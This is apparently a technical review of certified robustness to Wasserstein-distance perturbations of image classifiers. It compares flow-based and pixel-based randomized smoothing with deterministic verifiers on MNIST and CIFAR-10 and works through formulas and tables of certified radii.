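Both methods apply the same L1 certificate. The baseline halves its radius because the L1 distance between pixel values counts moved mass twice. In flow space, moving mass m by one pixel changes only the flow across the shared boundary, by m, so the radius doesn't need to be halved.

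Under the L2 ground distance, the gain falls to √2. Only the flow certificate needs the division by √2 that allows for diagonal moves.

Flow smoothing gains only a factor of 2, even though the baseline's inequality can be loose by a factor of 54 on an MNIST image. The inequality is that loose for long moves, but the radius of a ball depends on the worst move in it. For the baseline, the worst moves are those of one pixel, where the inequality is tight. Flow smoothing doubles the mass certified for these moves and loses the baseline's unneeded protection against long ones. The table shows the mass each certificate covers when both have an L1 radius of 0.02, each in its own space.

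| Distance moved | Mass certified by pixel smoothing | Mass certified by flow smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 1% | 2% |
| 2 pixels | 1% | 1% |
| 10 pixels | 1% | 0.2% |
| 54 pixels (corner to corner) | 1% | 0.037% |

When mass moves two pixels, both certificates cover the same amount, as in the three-pixel example above, where the L1 distance was 0.4 in both spaces. When mass moves farther, pixel smoothing covers more. So flow smoothing can have a larger Wasserstein radius without withstanding every alteration that pixel smoothing withstands. The larger radius means that its certified set fits the Wasserstein ball better, which is an advantage only if that ball correctly describes what an attacker may do.

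The constant factors also assume that p is the same for both methods, which is unlikely because the noisy images look different. In flow smoothing, each pixel away from the edges exchanges mass with four neighbours, so its noise has a standard deviation of 2σ instead of σ. Despite the larger noise, Levine and Feizi found that p rises and that the measured gain on MNIST exceeds √2.

### Better L1 certificates and other kinds of noise

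Flow smoothing can use any L1 certificate, including the tight Laplace formula, which also improves the baseline. Levine and Feizi's older formula is looser. At p = 0.99, it certifies a radius of 1.62σ under the L1 ground distance, but a lower bound from *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that the leading class still has a probability of at least 90% at that distance.

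Yang and colleagues give one rule for a tight L1 radius when the noise on each coordinate is independent, and it covers Laplace, uniform and Gaussian noise. The radius is the value that the noise in a single coordinate stays below with probability p.

Gaussian noise has a further advantage because its certificate uses the ℓ2 norm. Moving mass m across a columns and down b rows changes a + b flows by m each, so the ℓ2 norm of the change is m√(a + b). Since a and b are whole numbers, this is at most m√(a² + b²), the mass times the L2 distance it moves. Summing over the moves in an optimal transport plan and applying the triangle inequality, we find that two images at Wasserstein distance ρ under the L2 ground distance are joined by a flow of ℓ2 norm at most ρ. The Gaussian radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is therefore a valid Wasserstein radius under L2 with no division by √2. It is also valid under L1, because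 L1 distances are never smaller than L2 distances.

The following table gives the certified Wasserstein radii under the L2 ground distance, in units of σ, and their gain over the radii certified by applying the same kind of noise to pixels.

| Noise on flows | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | Gain under L1 | Gain under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, formula used by Levine and Feizi | 0.55 | 1.15 | 1.73 | 2 | √2 |
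| Laplace, tight formula | 0.80 | 1.96 | 3.11 | 2 | √2 |
| Uniform | 0.98 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 2 | √2 |
| Gaussian | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 | √2 | √2 |

The factor of 2 thus depends on using an L1 certificate. With Gaussian noise, moving mass m by one pixel has an ℓ2 size of √2·m in pixel space and m in flow space, so the gain is √2 under either ground distance.

At each p in the table, Gaussian noise on pixels certifies a larger radius than Levine and Feizi's formula does for noise of the same σ on flows. Their certificate is guaranteed to beat pixel smoothing at equal p and σ only if the pixels receive Laplace noise and the baseline uses the same formula. Their experiments all use Laplace noise, so they do not show how much a network's p would change under uniform or Gaussian noise on the flows.

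### Colour images

For colour images, Levine and Feizi give each of the red, green and blue channels its own flows, with none between channels. A 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image has 1,984 flows per channel and 5,952 in all. The noise on each flow is independent, and the formula for the radius is the same as for a greyscale image.

The proof works because the transport problem splits into three when mass cannot change channel. The cost and constraints of the transport plan separate by channel, so the total Wasserstein distance is the sum of the three channels' transport costs. Lemma 1 applies to each channel after its mass is rescaled to 1, and undoing the rescaling multiplies the distance and the flow norm by the same factor. Combining the flow with the smallest L1 norm from each channel gives a single flow whose L1 norm is the total distance. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

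This certificate covers only altered images with the same mass in each channel as the original. If an attacker turns a single red pixel green, no flow can transform the original into the altered image, so the change lies outside every certified ball, however small it looks. The same holds for a slight colour tint across the whole photograph.

### Noisy images with negative pixels

Random flows can take more mass from a pixel than it contains, which makes its value negative. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, and a black pixel becomes negative in half of all noisy copies because the noise is symmetric. At σ = 0.01, the noise on a typical pixel has a standard deviation of 0.02, about fifteen times the average pixel value. Wegel and colleagues note that a random flow has almost no chance of giving a valid image at this resolution.

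The proof allows the noisy copies to have negative pixel values. Theorem 1 requires the original and altered images to be valid, but the noisy copies only have to be inputs that the base classifier accepts, and a neural network accepts negative numbers. The drawback is that smoothing also protects against flows that no attacker could use, such as those that take mass out of a black pixel, which may reduce the certified radius. Methods that do not rely on random noise can exclude such flows explicitly.

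Noisy images can be repaired before they are classified, for instance by setting negative pixels to zero and rescaling the image. The certificate stays valid if the repair is a fixed operation applied after the noise, because the repair is then part of the base classifier. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows this for Gaussian noise, and the same is true for Laplace noise on flows.

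Discarding invalid copies and counting votes among the rest is different, because the share of discarded copies can change from one image to another. Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the usual Gaussian formula, applied to the remaining votes, certifies a radius of 0.19 although the label changes at a distance of 0.1. Levine and Feizi's condition would still hold under this rule, because it depends only on the ratio between the vote shares of the leading class and its rivals, and discarding copies rescales both by the same factor. The tight Laplace formula could fail, since it assumes that the votes include every noisy copy. But on MNIST the rule would discard almost every copy and leave too few votes to certify anything.

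## Measured radii: flow smoothing against pixel smoothing

At equal σ and equal top-class probability p, flow smoothing certifies √2 times the radius of the pixel-smoothing baseline under the L2 ground distance. A trained network rarely has the same p under both kinds of noise, so the actual advantage has to be measured experimentally. Levine and Feizi compared the two methods on MNIST but measured only flow smoothing on CIFAR-10.

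### How Levine and Feizi measured the radii

They trained a separate base classifier for each noise level, using the network designs of Wong and colleagues and the same kind of noise as at test time. Each image appeared once per epoch with one draw of noise, and all 128 images in a batch shared that draw to save computation.

Training the network on noisy images greatly increases the share of test images that smoothing can certify. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that, with Laplace noise on CIFAR-10 pixels and the tight formula, the method certifies 60.4% of test images to an L1 radius of 0.5 with this training and 12.8% without it.

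Levine and Feizi certify each image using 10,000 noisy copies, at 95% confidence. Every radius they report is for the L2 ground distance, so the flow radii are already divided by √2. They give one figure per setting and don't report the spread over repeated training runs.

### Results on MNIST

In the table below, "accuracy" is the smoothed classifier's accuracy and "base accuracy" is the base classifier's accuracy on noisy images, both in percent. "None" means the smoothed classifier had no median certified radius.

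| σ | Flow: accuracy | Flow: base accuracy | Flow: median radius | Pixel: accuracy | Pixel: base accuracy | Pixel: median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.71 | 97.94 | 0.0101 | 98.87 | 97.47 | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 97.98 | 94.95 | 0.0132 | 97.44 | 89.32 | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 93.99 | 79.72 | 0.0095 | 91.11 | 67.08 | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.22 | 43.67 | 0 | 61.44 | 33.80 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 49.41 | 30.26 | 0 | 34.92 | 25.56 | none |
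| 0.2 | 31.80 | 25.13 | none | 24.02 | 22.85 | none |
| 0.5 | 22.58 | 22.67 | none | 22.57 | 22.70 | none |

The best median certified radius is 0.0132 for flow smoothing, at σ = 0.01, and 0.0062 for pixel smoothing, at σ = 0.005. Flow smoothing's median radius is therefore about 2.1 times as large when each method uses its best noise level, but its accuracy is slightly lower, at 97.98% against 98.87%.

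Comparing the methods at the same σ gives ratios of 1.6, 2.5 and 3.2 in the first three rows. The largest ratio is the least informative, because nobody would choose σ = 0.02 for the baseline, which certifies less than half as much there as at σ = 0.005.

The baseline does best at the smallest σ that Levine and Feizi tried, so a smaller one might have done slightly better. But with 10,000 samples, no σ below 0.005 can give the baseline a radius above 0.0072, and flow smoothing's radius is still 1.8 times that.

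The gap is wider under the L1 ground distance. The flow radius no longer has to be divided by √2, so it rises to 0.0187, while the baseline stays at 0.0062, a ratio of 3.0.

A radius of 0.0132 corresponds to moving 1.3% of the ink by one pixel. A typical MNIST digit contains about as much ink as 100 fully white pixels, so the certificate covers moving a little more than one such pixel's worth of ink by one pixel.

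Some medians in the table are 0, even though flow smoothing at σ = 0.05 still labels 74% of images correctly. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent class, which may have well under half the votes, but the certificate bounds every rival by 1 − p and so requires a majority. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, describe this as a gap between a smoothed classifier's accuracy and its certified accuracy near radius zero. A median of 0 apparently means that the leading class was correct for at least half of the images but had a provable majority for fewer than half.

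### Splitting the gain

At equal σ, the ratio of the two radii is √2 times the ratio of the two values of ln(p/(1 − p)). Dividing the measured ratio by √2 therefore isolates the part due to the network's better performance under flow noise. We can also calculate the lower bound on p that produced each median.

| σ | Flow median ÷ pixel median | Part due to higher p | p at the flow median | p at the pixel median |
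|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.63 | 1.15 | 0.9997 | 0.9991 |
| 0.01 | 2.49 | 1.76 | 0.995 | 0.953 |
| 0.02 | 3.17 | 2.24 | 0.870 | 0.700 |

At σ = 0.01, the bound allows 0.5% of noisy copies of the median image to get a wrong label under flow noise, compared with 4.7% under pixel noise. This difference contributes more to the ratio than the constant √2 does.

For the best medians, the ratio of 2.13 splits into factors of √2 and 1.5. The 1.5 arises because flow smoothing's noise level σ is twice as high here, while its value of ln(p/(1 − p)) is about 25% lower.

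The 1.5 can also be interpreted as the ratio of flow noise to pixel noise at which both disturb a network equally. Suppose that flow noise of standard deviation sσ disturbs a network exactly as much as pixel noise of standard deviation σ. Flow smoothing can then use s times the noise at the same p, and its best radius is √2·s times the baseline's best. The measured medians imply that s is about 1.5.

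The base accuracies provide a rough check on this value. We interpolated between the rows of the MNIST table to find the pixel noise that leaves the base classifier as accurate as each level of flow noise does. Flow noise at σ = 0.01 matches pixel noise at about 0.0062, 0.02 matches about 0.0135, and 0.05 matches about 0.038. The corresponding values of s are 1.6, 1.5 and 1.3.

### Why the network copes better with flow noise

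This tolerance is surprising at first, because flow smoothing gives an interior pixel four times the noise variance that pixel smoothing does. Levine and Feizi explain it by looking at patches instead of single pixels. A classifier might well rely on the total brightness of a k × k patch, which on MNIST indicates whether part of the digit passes through that region.

Pixel noise adds k² independent errors to the total mass of a k×k patch, one for each pixel, so the variance of the total is k²σ². Flow noise inside the patch moves mass between its pixels and leaves the total unchanged. Only the 4k flows across the patch's border affect the total, so its variance under flow noise is 4kσ².

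| Patch width k | Variance under pixel noise (units of σ²) | Variance under flow noise (units of σ²) | Flow ÷ pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 7 | 49 | 28 | 0.57 |
| 14 | 196 | 56 | 0.29 |

Flow noise changes a patch's total mass more than pixel noise does when the patch is less than four pixels wide, by the same amount at four pixels, and less above that. Flow noise leaves the total mass of the whole image unchanged, whereas pixel noise gives it a variance of 784σ².

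Shape matters too, because the comparison is between a region's area and the length of its border. A line one pixel wide has more than twice as much variance under flow noise as under pixel noise, whatever its length. For a line two pixels wide, flow noise is always slightly worse. For a line three pixels wide, flow noise is better once the line is more than six pixels long. Pen strokes in MNIST are only a few pixels wide, so flow noise probably doesn't help a network detect them. It helps with coarser features, such as how much ink lies in one part of the image.

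A network may also compare two regions instead of measuring one. The difference between the sums of two adjacent k × k patches has variance 2k²σ² under pixel noise. Under flow noise the variance is 10kσ², because each flow across the shared border counts twice and so contributes four times the variance. Flow noise therefore gives a lower variance only when k is greater than 5.

We can extend the comparison to every pattern by splitting the image into waves, as image compression does. Pixel noise has the same variance for every wave, while flow noise has little variance for slow waves and up to eight times as much as pixel noise for the fastest. For vertical or horizontal stripes, flow noise is weaker if the stripes repeat at intervals longer than six pixels. On a 28 × 28 image, it is weaker for only 77 of the 784 waves. The advantage of flow noise therefore depends on the classifier getting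 most of its information from those 77 waves.

The patch argument also predicts the size of the advantage. For a patch k pixels wide, the standard deviation of the total is √k/2 times larger under pixel noise than under flow noise. Setting √k/2 equal to the values of s from the base accuracies, 1.3 to 1.6, gives patches about 7 to 10 pixels wide. That is a plausible size for the parts of a digit, so the measurements are consistent with the argument, though far from proving it.

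Levine and Feizi offer the argument as an intuition and do not test it on its own. A test might resemble the experiments by Yang and colleagues, who found that networks trained on uniform pixel noise were more accurate than those trained on Laplace noise of the same σ. The difference was present in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and larger in the more modern Wide ResNet. It disappeared in a fully connected network, whose architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours. It also disappeared when they applied a fixed rotation to the noise, which mixes the values of different pixels.

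How much a particular kind of noise helps therefore depends on the network as well as the images. The factor of 1.5 may differ for other architectures, but the √2 follows from the proof and is the same for all of them.

### Results on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi obtained these results with flow smoothing:

| σ | Accuracy | Base accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 87.01 | 86.02 | 0.000101 |
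| 0.0001 | 83.39 | 82.08 | 0.000179 |
| 0.0002 | 77.57 | 75.46 | 0.000223 |
| 0.0005 | 68.75 | 65.12 | 0.000209 |
| 0.001 | 61.65 | 57.03 | 0.000127 |

The classifier with the best median, 0.000223, is 9.4 percentage points less accurate than the one at the smallest σ, a larger drop than on MNIST. Raising σ from 0.0002 to 0.0005 lowers accuracy by nearly nine more points but hardly changes the median, so the two classifiers would seem about equally good from their medians alone.

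The best radius on CIFAR-10 is 59 times smaller than on MNIST, but much of that gap comes from normalisation. Before normalisation, a CIFAR-10 image of medium brightness has a total mass of 1,536, about 15 times that of a typical MNIST digit. In the original units, the CIFAR-10 certificate covers moving about 0.34 units of mass by one pixel, where one unit is the maximum value of one colour at one pixel. The MNIST certificate covers about 1.35 units, four times as much.

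### The limit set by the number of samples

Two of the medians in these tables reflect the number of samples more than the classifier. Even when all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only about 0.9997, which limits the flow radius to 2.03σ.

The limit is 0.0101 at σ = 0.005 and 0.000101 at σ = 0.00005, exactly the medians that Levine and Feizi report for MNIST and CIFAR-10, respectively. One dissenting vote would have lowered these radii to 0.0096 and 0.000096, so at least half of the test images in each dataset must have received 10,000 identical votes. The certificates do not measure how much more robust those images are.

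The medians at the smallest σ also depend on the confidence level. At the 99.9% that Cohen and colleagues used, 10,000 identical votes would give a certified radius of 0.0091 on MNIST instead of 0.0101.

Taking ten times as many samples would raise the limit at 95% confidence only from 2.03σ to 2.60σ, or 0.0130 at σ = 0.005. If the votes remained unanimous, the most accurate flow classifier on MNIST would then almost match the best median in the table. Some of the apparent benefit of raising σ from 0.005 to 0.01 therefore comes from the sample size.

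The limit has less effect on the other results. The best median radii for flow smoothing are 65% of the limit on MNIST and 55% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST median of 0.0132 corresponds to roughly 39 dissenting votes in 10,000. If that is the true share, unlimited sampling would raise the radius to only about 0.0139.

The baseline's upper limit on the radius, 1.43σ, is lower than flow smoothing's. At σ = 0.005, the baseline median is 86% of its limit, while the flow median is at its limit, so the ratio of 1.6 there may understate the advantage of flow smoothing.

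### Whether the gain survives a tighter certificate

Levine and Feizi apply the older Laplace formula in both spaces. The tight one, due to Teng and colleagues, also follows from the lower bound in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*. Converted to Wasserstein radii under the L2 ground distance, it gives

- (σ/2) ln(1/(2(1 − p))) for noise on flows
- (σ/(2√2)) ln(1/(2(1 − p))) for noise on pixels.

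For a given σ, the older radius and the tight radius both depend only on p and increase with it. The median image is therefore the same under either formula, so we can convert the published medians without running the networks again. We calculated the tight radii below from those rounded medians.

| σ | Flow: published | Flow: tight formula | Pixel: published | Pixel: tight formula | Ratio with tight formula |
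|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0101 | 0.0186 | 0.0062 | 0.0112 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.0132 | 0.0230 | 0.0053 | 0.0083 | 2.8 |
| 0.02 | 0.0095 | 0.0135 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 3.7 |

With the tight formula, the best radii become 0.023 for flow smoothing and 0.011 for pixel smoothing. Their ratio falls slightly, from 2.13 to 2.05, because the tight formula helps most when p is close to 1 and pixel smoothing's best result has the higher p. So flow smoothing's advantage on MNIST does not depend on the loose formula. But pixel smoothing with the tight formula certifies a radius of 0.0112, more than the 0.0101 that Levine and Feizi published for flow smoothing at the same σ.

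On CIFAR-10, the same conversion raises the best flow median from 0.000223 to about 0.00038, still at σ = 0.0002. We can estimate the missing baseline from the results of Yang and colleagues, who used Laplace noise on pixels with the tight formula. They certified 61% of test images to an L1 radius of 0.5 and 39% to a radius of 1, so their median is between the two, probably near 0.75. For an image of medium brightness, this converts to a Wasserstein radius of about 0.00024, so the flow median is roughly 1.5 times as large.

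This estimate is less reliable than the MNIST comparison because Yang and colleagues trained a different network, a Wide ResNet, and used 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports nearly the same figures for this certificate, 60.4% and 38.8%. It also reports 55.7% and 33.2% for the older formula, but those results are hard to use here. At a radius of 2, the older formula does better than the tight one, 17.0% against 16.3%, which is impossible if both use the same p and bound every rival by 1 − p. The two sets of results must differ in some other way, such as the trained networks or the bound on the rival.

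### Other noise and other L1 certificates

Uniform noise gives a stronger baseline on CIFAR-10, about 0.00049 at medium brightness in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. The tight Laplace formula raises flow smoothing above 0.00024, the value for a completely white image, but not to 0.00049.

Stability training, which penalises a network for giving different predictions on an image and its noisy copy, improves the baseline a little more. It raises the share of images that reach an L1 radius of 1.5 from 51% to 53%, and 47% reach a radius of 2. Flow smoothing could use the same kind of training, so this part of the baseline's lead is only weak evidence for smoothing pixels rather than flows.

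Uniform noise may help less on flows than it does on pixels. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to higher accuracy under noise rather than to the formula, and the accuracy gain disappeared when they rotated the noise. In flow smoothing, the noise on each pixel away from the edges is a sum of four separate draws. This sum is closer to a bell curve than to a uniform distribution, so the network might lose much of the benefit. But mixing four neighbours is a much milder change than rotating the whole image, and only an experiment could show how much of the benefit remains.

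The same reasoning makes Gaussian noise on flows attractive. The noisy images should look much like those with Laplace noise, and the Gaussian certificate needs no division by √2 for the L2 ground distance. If p at the best MNIST settings stayed the same, the radii would be about 0.026 for flows and 0.011 for pixels, though p would probably change at least a little.

Pixel smoothing has another advantage because every altered image must keep its pixel values between 0 and 1. *Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* uses this restriction to derive larger L1 radii with the same classifier and noise. Halving those radii would give a stronger baseline. The restriction excludes many changes on MNIST, where most pixels are black and can only get brighter. Flows have no such fixed range. The requirement that pixels stay non-negative limits combinations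 of up to four flows, so the formulas would need a new derivation.

The deterministic method in Levine and Feizi's 2021 paper would remove the sampling limit, but it is also hard to transfer to flows. With added noise, it does not matter which flow represents an image, but with midpoints of intervals, two flows that represent the same image can give the network different inputs, so the vote depends on which one we choose. Fixing one flow per image would make the vote well defined, but the chosen flows for two similar images might be far apart, and the certificate would then fail.

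The strongest L1 results for pixels come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing*, which reports that 76.1% of CIFAR-10 images reach an L1 radius of 3. At medium brightness, that would put the baseline above 0.00098, more than twice the flow radius with the tight formula. This baseline is sound only if the method's linear approximation of the network never overstates p.

### Later measurements

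Few researchers have measured certified Wasserstein radii since. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (Wang, Xiong and Lou, 2023) applies Levine and Feizi's method to electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Each recording is one-dimensional, so its flows are unique and the certificate needs no correction for diagonal moves.

At σ = 0.01, Wang and colleagues report that certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, then stops falling beyond a radius of 0.1. This plateau is probably an artefact. A radius of 0.1 at that noise level requires p to be within about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of 1, but they average the network's output over just 100 noisy copies and mention no confidence bound. Even 100 agreeing copies would support a radius of only about 0.012 at 95% confidence. The radii they report are therefore not comparable with those for MNIST or CIFAR-10.

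For images, no later work appears to report larger radii from flow smoothing on either dataset. The only newer certified W1 radii seem to come from Wegel and colleagues, who certify a small MNIST network without adding noise. Their radii are about four times as large as those of a smoothed classifier with similar accuracy.

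## Certificates without randomness: pixel intervals and flow constraints

Wegel and colleagues obtained their larger radii with a verifier, a program that computes bounds on a network's outputs from its weights. A verifier's certificate applies to the original classifier instead of a smoothed one and involves no sampling error. Verifiers existed before flow smoothing, but Wong and colleagues concluded in 2019 that these programs could not yet handle a Wasserstein ball.

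### The interval obstacle

A verifier has to bound the network's scores over every allowed image. The ReLU units make this difficult. Each one outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If z has the same sign for every allowed image, the unit is linear and easy to bound. If z can have either sign, the verifier bounds the unit's output with straight lines above and below it. These lines are further apart when the range of z is wider, which makes the bounds on the scores looser.

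Many verifiers compute the ranges from a separate interval for each pixel. In a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around a normalised image x, at most ρ of the mass can move to another pixel, so the value of pixel k lies between max(0, x_k − ρ) and x_k + ρ. Each interval is correct by itself, but together they allow every pixel to change by ρ at once, while an attacker can change only one or two pixels by that much.

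In a uniform grey image of 28 × 28 pixels, each pixel has a mass of 1/784, or about 0.0013. At ρ = 1/784, an attacker can empty or double any one pixel. The intervals then allow a total mass anywhere between 0 and 2, although the true total is always 1. A neuron that adds up all the pixels therefore never changes, but the verifier has to treat its value as highly uncertain.

The error is also large for more realistic neurons. If a neuron's weights are all +1 or −1, moving mass ρ by one pixel changes its weighted sum by at most 2ρ. Intervals of ±ρ for 784 pixels allow a change of 784ρ, which is 392 times as much.

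Wong and colleagues write that the intervals "immediately become vacuous", but the intervals are narrow when the radius ρ is much smaller than the mass of one pixel. In a typical MNIST digit, a white pixel holds about 1% of the mass, so the intervals of inked pixels span their full range at a radius of about 0.01. The best median radius from flow smoothing is larger, at 0.0132. On CIFAR-10, an average colour value in one pixel holds 0.00033 of the mass, and flow smoothing's best median radius is 0.00032 under the L1 ground distance. Pixel intervals therefore become vacuous at about the radii that flow smoothing can certify.

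For smaller radii, existing ℓ∞ certificates provide another baseline. No pixel can change by more than W1, so dividing an ℓ∞ certificate's radius by the image's total mass gives a Wasserstein certificate. Wong and colleagues tested networks with provable ℓ∞ robustness of 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. For typical images, these convert to Wasserstein radii of about 0.001 on MNIST, 13 times smaller than flow smoothing's best median, and 0.000005 on CIFAR-10, more than 40 times smaller.

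Yet under the paper's attack at a Wasserstein radius of 0.1, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell only from 66% to 61%, while an ordinary network's fell to 3%. The tiny certificate may therefore reflect the conversion more than the network, although a stronger attack could narrow the gap between certified and measured robustness.

### Bounding a neuron without pixel intervals

The first layer of neurons can be bounded directly, without the intervals, because each neuron computes a linear function of the image before its ReLU. Bounding the layer then means maximizing linear functions over the ball. Wong and colleagues note that their type of verifier also needs the maximum of a linear function over the ball, and they derive a fast algorithm for it.

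In an L1 ball of radius r, the total change to the inputs is at most r, so a weighted sum changes by at most r times its largest absolute weight. It changes most when the whole change is made to the input with that weight. *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula in a verifier called FROWN, which builds on an earlier verifier, CROWN. CROWN places one line above and one below each activation function and works backwards until it has bounded every neuron by linear functions of the input. The formula then bounds the neuron's range over the ball. FROWN improves on CROWN by searching for the lines that give the tightest bounds.

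FROWN can certify L1 balls in pixel space, which gives a deterministic version of the baseline certificate. It needs to work on flows instead of pixels to use transport distances properly.

### Folding flows into the first layer

Wegel and colleagues do this without changing the verifier. An image with flow coordinates δ relative to a reference image R is R + Aδ. If the network's first layer computes Wx + b, substituting gives

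W(R + Aδ) + b = (WA)δ + (WR + b).

This is again an ordinary first layer, with weights WA and biases WR + b. The new network takes 1,512 flows instead of 784 pixels for an MNIST image, and all later layers stay the same. Certifying an L1 ball around the image's flow certifies the Wasserstein ball of the same radius. The method works for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, as long as the first operation is affine and an L1 verifier exists for the rest.

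A flow from pixel a to its neighbour b removes mass at a and adds it at b, so the flow's new weight is w_b − w_a. The largest-weight formula then gives a first-layer neuron a range of ±ρ times the largest difference between the weights of adjacent pixels. For a neuron that adds up all the pixels, every difference is zero, so the verifier correctly bounds its change at zero.

The method works because the verifier applies one budget to all flows together. If each flow had its own interval of ±ρ, the total flow could reach 1,512ρ, far outside the ball, so flow coordinates alone would not remove the interval obstacle.

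### A linear classifier, worked exactly

A linear classifier shows how much this can gain. Suppose that the score of the correct class minus that of its only rival is w·x + b, and call its value on the original image the margin m. Moving mass across the boundary between two adjacent pixels changes the score difference by the mass times the difference between their weights. The cheapest flow that removes the margin uses the boundary with the largest difference, so

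flow radius = m / (largest weight difference between adjacent pixels).

With several rivals, the smallest such radius applies.

For the L1 baseline, the most damaging change that preserves total mass takes mass from the pixel with the highest weight and adds it to the pixel with the lowest. Each unit of moved mass reduces the score by the full range of the weights and changes the image by 2 in L1. The L1 radius is therefore 2m divided by the range, and halving it gives

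baseline radius = m / (highest weight − lowest weight).

An L1 verifier that ignores conservation of mass gives the same result if we first shift the weights so that the highest and lowest are equally far from zero. Adding a constant to every weight and subtracting it from the bias does not affect the scores of normalised images. Without this shift, the baseline can be much lower even though the scores are the same.

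The gain from using flows is therefore the full range of the weights divided by the largest difference between neighbouring weights. If the weights rise evenly across 28 columns, the range is 27 steps, so the gain is 27. If they also rise at the same rate down the rows, the gain is 54, the largest possible on this grid. On a checkerboard, neighbouring weights differ by the full range, so the gain is 1.

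The table below compares these radii with those from smoothing. All four methods certify the same classifier, because with symmetric noise the majority vote of a two-class linear classifier agrees with the classifier itself. The radii use the L1 ground distance and are in units of the margin divided by the largest step between neighbours. The smoothing entries are upper limits from Levine and Feizi's formula for 10,000 samples at 95% confidence.

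| Weights on a 28 × 28 grid | Verifier on pixels, halved | Verifier on flows | Smoothing pixels | Smoothing flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise evenly across columns | 0.037 | 1 | 0.0018 | 0.030 |
| Rise evenly across rows and columns | 0.019 | 1 | 0.0013 | 0.021 |
| 0 in left half, 1 in right half | 1 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.15 |
| Checkerboard of 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.021 |

When the weights rise across columns, flow smoothing certifies at most 3% of the radius the verifier proves on flows, and slightly less than the verifier's halved pixel radius. The tight Laplace formula would raise the smoothing entries by at most 83%. Smoothing loses so much because the noise disturbs every flow at once, so it has to be weak enough for the classifier to withstand hundreds of random flows, whereas the attacker's small budget is most effective on a single boundary.

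The classifier in the third row compares the ink in two halves of an image. The verifier gains nothing from flows here, although the classifier seems well suited to a transport distance, because mass can cross the dividing line in one step. Flows help only when the weights change gradually across the image. A penalty on differences between neighbouring weights during training might therefore raise the certified radius, if the margin did not shrink as much.

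These patterns are extremes, and a deep network does not apply one fixed set of weights to its pixels. But the same rule applies to its first-layer neurons, so large differences between neighbouring weights make those neurons' ranges wide.

### Excluding impossible flows

The flow radius above may be lower than the true robust radius because the smallest flow may not produce a valid image. The steepest boundary may lie in the black margin of a digit, where there is no ink to move, or the flow may take more mass from a pixel than the pixel holds.

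Wegel and colleagues remove such flows by adding the condition R + Aδ ≥ 0, one linear inequality per pixel. Every flow preserves total mass, so no condition on it is needed. The verifier then needs to certify only the part of the L1 ball that satisfies these inequalities, which is a convex polytope (a region with flat sides). In their worked example of a linear classifier, the restriction made the certified radius about 1.6 times larger. The same approach could cover Hu and colleagues' requirement that no pixel become brighter than white, since that is another linear inequality per pixel.

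The restriction also makes an exact answer possible for a general network. Suppose the nearest image with a different label is at Wasserstein distance ε. Some flow of L1 norm ε produces that image. Any flow with a smaller L1 norm that satisfies the inequalities produces a valid image closer than ε, so that image has the original label. A complete verifier, which always finds a proof when one exists, will therefore certify every radius below ε and none above it.

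Of the seven combinations that Wegel and colleagues list, only a complete verifier with the inequalities makes the method complete. An incomplete verifier may give bounds that are too loose. Without the inequalities, even a search with a complete verifier may find a flow that changes the label only by making a pixel negative, and the method will then report a radius that is too small.

Complete verification requires a lot of computation, however, and Wegel and colleagues used FROWN, an incomplete method. They describe it as suitable for convex polytopes, but Lyu and colleagues derive its formulas only for ℓp balls, so the formulas would have to be extended to handle the inequalities.

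### Does the reference image matter?

Wegel and colleagues also tested whether the choice of reference image affects the result. They certified a fully connected three-layer network on 100 MNIST images with six references: two of random noise, two with all their mass on one random pixel, and two MNIST digits. The average radius hardly changed between references, but the radii of individual images differed considerably. Taking the largest of the six radii for each image improved the results substantially, and they recommend this as a form of fine-tuning.

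The differences are surprising, because the reference cancels out of FROWN's formulas. The new weights WA do not depend on it. At the centre of the ball, the first layer computes

(WA)δ + WR + b = W(R + Aδ) + b = Wx + b,

which is the same for every reference and every flow that leads to x. The inequalities also stay the same when we write them in terms of changes to the image. In exact arithmetic, all six references should give the same radius.

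The variation must therefore come from the implementation. FROWN's numerical search may have stopped at different lines for different references, in which case every radius is still valid, including the largest. Alternatively, some computed flows may not have reproduced the image exactly, so that FROWN certified a slightly different input. Taking the largest radius would then be unsafe. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* does not give enough detail to tell which happened.

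Using the image itself as the reference is a simple way to avoid the question. Its flow is then zero, so there is no transport problem to solve before certification.

### How much larger are the radii?

Wegel and colleagues compared their fine-tuned results with those of a smoothed classifier from Levine and Feizi that had a similar MNIST accuracy, about 98%. They report that their certified radii were larger "by a factor of around four", but say they do not claim better guarantees in general.

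The comparison may mix two ground distances. Wegel and colleagues define W1 with the L1 ground distance, whereas Levine and Feizi's published radii use L2. Wegel and colleagues do not say whether they converted those radii. If they did not, the advantage in the same units is about 2.8.

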